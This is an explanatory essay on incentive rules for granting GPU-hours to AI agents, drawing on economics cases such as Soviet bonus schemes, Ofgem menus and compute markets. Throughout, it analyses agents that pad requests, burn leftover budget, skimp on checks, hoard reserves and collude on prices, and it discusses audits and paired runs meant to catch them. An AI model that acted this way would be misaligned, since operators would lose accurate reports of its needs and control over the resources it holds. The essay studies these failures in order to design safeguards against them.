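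A single agent that sends all 40 emails is easier to deal with, at least in theory, because it incurs the penalty for the block when it sends the email that triggers it. In practice, the agent must estimate each email's effect on its auxiliary goals, and that effect can be too small to distinguish from estimation error, whereas the operator can measure unspent dollars exactly. Training with both penalties might therefore teach an agent to spend its whole budget more reliably than to avoid small harms, though nobody appears to have tested this.

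The evidence for relative reachability also comes from small grids, and Krakovna and colleagues say that computing it exactly is impractical in anything more complex. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner and colleagues' approach to language-model agents. It uses scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts the weight as violations occur. The overseers score one proposed action at a time, so they could approve each of the 40 emails unless they also considered those already sent.

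## What could make requests honest without rewarding consumption?

A better rule than an idle penalty would still give the agent a reason to ask for less, without rewarding it for using hours it doesn't need. Several rules do this in theory, but each has a drawback, such as leading the agent to skip checks or hoard hours.

### Charging for requests and paying for returns

Suppose the operator charges the agent *p* points for each GPU-hour it requests and refunds ρ points for each hour it returns, where *p* > ρ > 0. The agent then earns ρ for returning a leftover hour and nothing for burning it, so returning is better even if burning takes no effort and nobody would notice.

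The charge still restrains the request. One more requested hour costs *p*, and the agent gets ρ back if it turns out not to need the hour. By the same reasoning as under the idle penalty, it keeps adding hours until

$$v\,\bigl(1-F(r)\bigr)+\rho\,F(r)=p\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(r)=\frac{v-p}{v-\rho}$$

In the earlier example, the agent needs between 0 and 100 hours, and each needed hour is worth 1 point. With a charge of 0.32 points per requested hour and a refund of 0.15 points per returned hour, the agent requests 80 hours. On average, it returns 32 and falls 2 short. An idle penalty of 0.25 points per hour gives the same figures, but only if the agent loses at least 0.25 points for each hour it burns.

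The gap between the charge and the refund limits the request. If the two were equal, the agent would ask for 100 hours, and if the refund were larger, it could earn points by requesting hours and returning them unused. A higher refund therefore requires a higher charge. All three pairs below lead to a request of 80 hours.

| Refund per returned hour | Charge per requested hour | Average net charge per job |
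|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.6 points |
| 0.15 | 0.32 | 20.8 points |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 32.0 points |

Unlike an idle penalty, this rule also deducts points for hours the job needs. An agent that can choose its jobs would therefore avoid large ones. The operator can correct for this by awarding a fixed number of points for each job, with more for the kinds of job that usually take longer. This bonus doesn't affect how much the agent requests, as long as its size doesn't depend on the request.

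A worse problem is that the agent may skimp on its work to collect the refund. Suppose it finishes with 20 hours left. Using one of them to check its result would raise its expected score by 0.1 points, but returning the hour earns 0.15, so it skips the check. That is the right choice if another user would get 0.15 points of value from the hour. But scores often understate the value of checking. If an undetected error would lose the operator 0.4 points of value on average and the score reflects only 0.1 of that, the refund has made the work worse.

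Giving the refund only when the task succeeds doesn't solve this. The small mathematics models described earlier earned a reward for unused tokens only when they answered correctly, and some still stopped too soon on hard problems.

Keeping the refund small helps. For an agent with no later task and nothing to gain from using up its hours, a refund of 0.01 is enough to make returning them the better choice, and the agent would skip only checks worth less than 0.01. A charge of about 0.21 would then keep the request at 80 hours. In training, though, larger differences in score might obscure one this small.

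### Small grants with free returns

The operator can also grant the hours in stages and take back any unused hours without penalty. If each stage is 20 hours, the agent in the example uses three stages on average and has about 10 hours left at the end, compared with 50 if it had received 100 at the start. It has no reason to burn the leftover hours, and it never runs short as long as the approver keeps granting new stages.

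Each stage needs a review, however. Suppose a review costs 1 point and an idle hour costs other users 0.25, as before.

| Size of each stage | Average number of reviews | Average hours left over | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 | 50 | 13.5 |
| 50 hours | 1.5 | 25 | 7.75 |
| 20 hours | 3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 10 hours | 5.5 | 5 | 6.75 |

The best size is the square root of 100 times the cost of a review divided by the cost of an idle hour, which here is 20 hours. The best idle penalty, with one review and no burning, would reduce the total only to 11.

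The agent has no reason to hold back, so only the size of the stage limits how much it uses. If reviews delay its work, it will ask for larger stages to avoid them. On a busy system, it may also have to wait for the next 20 hours while someone else uses the chips.

Staging can also lead an operator to approve a job they would have refused as a whole. Suppose a job needs 100 hours and is worth 50 points when finished but nothing before that, and the operator loses 0.6 points for each hour used. The whole job would lose the operator 60 points to gain 50, so they shouldn't start it. But if the agent says at the start that 60 hours will probably be enough, the operator may agree. After those 60 hours, finishing the job takes only 24 more points and still gains 50, so it makes sense to approve the remaining 40 hours. This can happen without any dishonesty, since agents tend to underestimate how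 many tokens a task will take.

### Letting an agent keep what it saves

Rollover gives an agent a reason not to burn unused hours, and the US Justice Department's year-end rush of IT purchases nearly disappeared under such a rule. But rollover also makes padding more attractive. If our agent requests 100 hours for every job and needs 50 on average, it will have about 500 in reserve after ten jobs.

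An agent might use a reserve of that size for something the operator would have refused. The reserve also hides the agent's real needs, because the agent can finish a badly planned job without asking anyone.

The operator can cap the reserve at, say, 50 hours and take back the rest without a penalty. The agent can then cover a moderate forecasting error on its own, and it still has no reason to burn the hours above the cap. The operator could instead subtract the reserve from the next grant, but then the agent gains nothing by saving, and the rule amounts to a clawback.

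Many agents exist for only one task, so the reserve would have to belong to something that lasts longer, such as the team or the program that starts the agents. That program must also pass on the incentive to save, because an agent scored only on whether its task succeeds has no reason to save hours for others.

### Credits for giving up a share

When several agents share a pool of chips, the operator can reward those that leave their share to others. Karma, an allocation scheme that Vuppalapati and colleagues presented in 2023, guarantees each user a fraction of its fair share and offers the rest first to users who have received the least so far. A user gains credits when others borrow what it gave up and loses credits when it borrows.

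*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) shows why a pool needs such a memory. Three agents each contribute one unit per round for three rounds. Two of them want two units every round, and the third wants nothing until the last round, when it wants six. If past allocations don't affect the split, the first two agents receive 4 units each in total and the third receives 1. If priority goes to whoever has received the least, as in Karma when the guaranteed fraction is zero, each receives 3.

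This also removes the reason to ask for too much. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) proves that under this kind of rule a user sharing a single resource never gains by overstating its demand. The extra units are worth nothing to the user, but they count towards what it has received, whether or not it burns them, and so lower its priority later.

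A user can sometimes gain by asking for too little, because taking less now means getting more later. But Fikioris and colleagues show that this can raise the user's total useful allocation by at most half, and finding the best moment requires knowing what everyone will want.

These proofs assume that every needed unit is worth the same. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues at Google, 2026) examines what happens when units differ in value. In one example, two agents share two units in each of two rounds. In the first round, only agent A can use the units, and each is worth 0.4 points to it. In the second round, both agents want both units, and each unit is worth 1 point to either agent.

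If the rule favours whoever has used less, agent A asks for nothing in the first round. The two units would bring it 0.8 points, but if it took them, it would lose a unit worth 1 point in the second round. A is skimping again, and the round's entire capacity of two units stands idle although A had useful work for it.

Sivan and colleagues also consider the opposite rule, which favours whoever has used more. Agent B then requests units it has no use for in the first round to keep its place in the second. This example is a small formal proof of the ratchet effect. They call this kind of rule much less natural, but an operator who bases an agent's next grant on its past use is using a very similar rule.

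Every version of the credit rule probably has such problems. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats all agents alike can simultaneously repay lenders fairly (by their definition), avoid leaving wanted units idle, and always make honesty the best policy. Their own rule, LendRecoup, achieves the first two but makes honesty best only for agents that ignore later rounds.

An agent with a single task doesn't care about later rounds anyway, so a lower priority in the future won't restrain its request.

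### Buying chips with credits

Google's Quota Marketplace handles differences in value with changing prices. Each team receives an income of credits and bids for chips, usually through an automated bidder, and the system updates prices about once a minute. Teams pay for the chips they occupy and can save unspent credits for later. A team that pads its request therefore spends more credits, and running pointless work on the extra chips doesn't earn those credits back.

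Sivan and colleagues compare two large pools of the same type of chip. Jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market pool on average, and 75% in a pool where administrators had divided up the chips in advance. The market pool also gave a much smaller share of chips to whatever work was waiting, 5.67% compared with 33.5%. But occupancy doesn't measure usefulness, since pointless jobs occupy chips too. The pools may also have differed in ways other than how they allocated chips.

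In an earlier simulation in Lai, Huberman and Fine's *Tycoon*, 100 users submitted tasks to ten machines and gave each task a weight that determined its share. When weights were free, self-interested users gave every task the maximum. Under heavy load, the machines spent their time on tasks that missed their deadlines, and the value of the completed work fell to zero. When users had to pay for weight from a fixed income of credits that they could save, the value stayed high. But the simulated users followed a set spending formula, and a language model may not budget as well.

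Even in a market, a Google team that runs out of credits can ask its administrators for a larger income, and it has the same reason to exaggerate as an agent asking for GPU-hours. Sivan and colleagues say such requests are relatively rare, and that they are easier to grant because the administrator doesn't have to take chips from anyone in particular. But extra credits raise prices for everyone else in the unit. If administrators cut the income of teams with large savings, those teams will also have a reason to spend.

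Credits lose their value when their holder has nothing left to buy. Deng, Fikioris and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart*, note that credits in markets like Google's have no value outside the market. An agent on its last job would therefore spend its savings even on work of very little value, much as a government department does in September. But it would have no reason to buy chips for work of no value at all, because nobody penalises leftover credits.

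Bidding agents might also learn to keep prices low together. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that language models have set prices above competitive levels without being told to collude. If bidding agents held prices below competitive levels, prices would no longer show which chips were scarce.

### Rewarding an accurate forecast

If an operator rewards an agent for how closely its forecast matches its later use, the agent can make a high forecast come true by using more. An agent that forecasts 100 hours, needs 60 and loses points for every hour of difference is in effect penalized for leaving the other 40 unused. NERSC's formula avoids this mainly because projects would be burning their own hours.

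Weitzman (1974), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, analyses a cleverer way of paying for forecasts, in a paper published in a journal two years later. A Soviet factory manager who earned a bonus for beating a target had a reason to persuade planners that the factory could produce very little. A reform made the bonus depend on the target as well. If the manager announces a target $\hat{y}$ and the factory then produces *y*, the bonus, leaving out a fixed amount, is

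$$B=\begin{cases}\beta\hat{y}+\alpha\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y\ge\hat{y}\\[2pt] \beta\hat{y}-\gamma\,(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y<\hat{y}\end{cases}\qquad 0<\alpha<\beta<\gamma$$

If α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.7, a manager who knows that the factory can produce 100 units earns the largest bonus, 30, by honestly announcing 100. Announcing 80 and producing 100 earns 28, because the last 20 units bring in only 0.2 each. Announcing 120 and producing 100 earns 22, because each missing unit reduces the bonus by 0.7.

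If the manager is uncertain, the best target is the one that the factory has a (β − α)/(γ − α) chance of missing, which is one in five with these numbers. This target is a quantile, as in the newsvendor problem, and the planner chooses which quantile by setting the three coefficients. The result assumes that the manager cares only about the average bonus. Snowberger's (1977) comment, also titled *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extends the analysis to managers who dislike risk.

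The scheme works badly if the operator replaces output with hours used. An agent would then earn 0.2 points for every hour beyond its forecast and lose 0.7 for every hour below it, so it would burn hours whether it was above or below the forecast. In lecture slides on the scheme, Grigoriadis notes that the model treats output as beyond the manager's control, although effort may also influence it. That assumption fits hours used poorly, because an agent can nearly always use more.

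The operator should instead reward hours saved. With a baseline of 100 hours and the same coefficients, an agent that forecasts *u* hours and uses *x* scores

$$\begin{cases}30-0.1u-0.2x & \text{if } x\le u\\[2pt] 30+0.4u-0.7x & \text{if } x>u\end{cases}$$

Under this contract, every hour used lowers the score, so the agent never gains by burning hours. In the running example, the agent forecasts 80 hours. Up to that forecast, the contract is equivalent to deducting 0.3 per requested hour and returning 0.2 per unused hour. The agent can also use further hours at a deduction of 0.7 each, which is less than a needed hour is worth, so the job never has to run short. But the agent will skimp on work worth less than 0.2 per hour, or less than 0.7 once it has passed its forecast.

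Grigoriadis says the Soviet scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet effect, since planners responded to a high target by demanding more the next time. An operator who lowers the baseline after every frugal job would create the same problem for an agent. Suppose this job needs 60 hours and the next two will need 100 each. An agent that honestly forecasts 60 hours and uses 60 scores 12 points on this job. If the baseline then drops to 60 for both later jobs, the agent loses 12 points on each. It would have done better to forecast 100 hours and waste 40. The operator could avoid this by fixing the baseline for several jobs in advance, or by setting it from other agents' work on similar jobs.

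### The menus offered to British energy networks

Ofgem, which regulates energy networks in Great Britain, used a menu based on the same idea. The networks are monopolies that recover their costs from customers, so they have a reason to exaggerate how much they will need to spend. In Ofgem's 2004 menu for electricity distributors' investment, a company's forecast determined its allowance and how much of any saving it could keep. The table shows three of the options, with all amounts as percentages of an estimate by Ofgem's consultants.

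| | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 120 | Forecast of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Share of savings kept | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Fixed payment | +2.5 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Reward if it spends 100 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

A company that expected to spend 100 did best by forecasting 100. One that expected to spend 120 did best with the middle option, which would cost it 2.4, compared with 3.5 or 3.4 for the other two. A company kept at least 20 pence of each pound it saved, whatever its forecast, so it had no reason to spend money just to match that forecast.

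Ofgem used versions of this menu for more than a decade, then dropped it from the price controls that began in 2021. Networks often spent less than their allowances, but that could have come from efficiency or from padded forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the menu made the networks honest.

A serious criticism of the menu is that it rewards honesty only if a company can't influence the estimate against which Ofgem judged its forecast, and regulators usually rely partly on information from the companies. Suppose a company that needs 100 forecasts 121, and this persuades the regulator to raise its estimate from 100 to 110. The forecast is then only 10% above the estimate, and under the 2004 terms the company would earn about 8 instead of 4.5.

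Estimating an agent's needs from its past runs has the same problem, because hours the agent burned on earlier jobs raise the estimate. The estimate should come from other agents, or from runs in which the agent had nothing to gain by using more.

### Checking what the hours were for

If an operator could tell useful work from burning, it could charge for each requested hour and refund the whole charge for hours that an audit found useful. Burned hours would get no refund. This would keep the idle penalty's best feature, since an agent would pay nothing for the hours it needs.

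Because audits make mistakes, adding a small refund for returned hours is safer. Suppose the charge is 0.30, the refund for a returned hour is 0.05, and the audit wrongly accepts one burned hour in ten. Burning an hour earns the agent 0.03 on average, while returning it earns 0.05. The agent loses 0.25 overall on each unused hour, so the agent in the example still requests 80. If the audit accepted one burned hour in four, burning would earn 0.075, and the agent would burn its leftover hours unless burning them took some effort.

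The difficulty is knowing what purpose an hour served. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) includes a simulation in which an audit flagged 91% of exaggerated reports, and lying left agents about 0.67 points worse off on average. But the penalty grows rapidly with the distance between an agent's report and a signal the auditor receives, so lying was bound to lose. The paper describes the result as useful for testing the penalty rule, not as a discovery about incentives. An operator who audits an agent's second round of checks has no such signal.

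An operator can run a software agent twice on the same job, a test that would be impossible with a government department. One run uses the usual rule, and the other has no penalty for returning unused hours and no effect on the agent's score. If the agent uses 100 hours in the first run and 60 in the second, with equally good results, it probably burned the other 40. Testing one job in 20 this way would add about 5% to the computing bill. Agents' use varies considerably by chance, so one pair of runs would prove little, but an average over many jobs could reveal burning that logs would not show. Apart from the rule, the two runs must look the same to the agent.

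A separate approver can also decide on the agent's requests. This doesn't give the agent a reason to burn its budget, as long as the approver doesn't count past use in the agent's favour. How well the approver restrains requests depends on what it knows. Most approvers in Ramp's tests did little better than guessing, and the strategic-calibration study gives reason to distrust an agent's own case for more hours. An approver would probably do better with records of similar jobs.

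### Do truthful rules work when preferences depend on the prompt?

All the payment rules above assume that an hour has a definite value to the agent. But a language model may put a different value on the same hour when its instructions change. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that this defeats the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the standard method in economics for getting people to report their preferences truthfully.

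In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, participants report how much they value each possible outcome. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. Each participant then does best by telling the truth, whatever the others report. Guo claims that for any payment scheme, some combination of prompts makes lying more profitable than telling the truth for at least one agent.

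The proof doesn't establish that honesty is the best policy, because its payment formula has the wrong sign. Suppose an agent values plan A at 10 points and plan B at 6, and the others together value A at 8 and B at 3. If everyone is honest, the mechanism picks A and the agent pays nothing, since the others would have chosen A without it. The agent could get B instead by sufficiently exaggerating how much it values B. Under the usual VCG rule, it would then pay 5 points for the others' loss and end up with 1 point instead of 10. Under Guo's formula, it would receive those 5 points and end up with 11. With the sign corrected, honesty is still the best policy under whatever prompt the agent has at the time.

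The measurements in Guo's thesis also suggest that reversals are rare. For four older models, including GPT-4, a change of prompt had an estimated 1.5% to 3.1% chance of reversing the model's preference. The models failed to choose the best option far more often, 11% to 19% of the time, even when finding it took only two steps of reasoning.

Even when a rule makes requests honest, they reflect the preferences that the prompt gave the agent, and the operator may not share them. Under the charge of 0.32 and refund of 0.15, our agent requests 80 hours when a needed hour is worth 1 point to it. If someone adds "finish this whatever it takes" to the prompt and the agent now values a needed hour at 3 points, it requests 94. Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore get a larger grant without the agent lying, so the operator needs to control the part of the prompt that says how much the task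 matters.

Guo's proposed remedy is useful even though the proof fails. It uses mechanisms in which the worst result of honesty at each step is at least as good as the best result of lying, so the agent needn't think far ahead. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer of ten more hours for three points has this property. This kind of mechanism would suit a request channel with small stages, and is much easier for the agent than choosing a quantile.

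Other experiments suggest that the choice of rule matters, but no rule works equally well with every model. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents came closer to the designer's intended result when the rules made honesty the best policy, but which of two rules produced more truth-telling depended on the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that truthfulness in a sealed-bid VCG auction also varied between models, although honesty was the best policy for all of them.

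Before relying on any of these rules, an operator can test whether requests depend on the prompt's wording by sending the same job through the request channel under several differently worded prompts. If the requests vary much more than the hours the job actually takes, they depend more on the wording than on the job.
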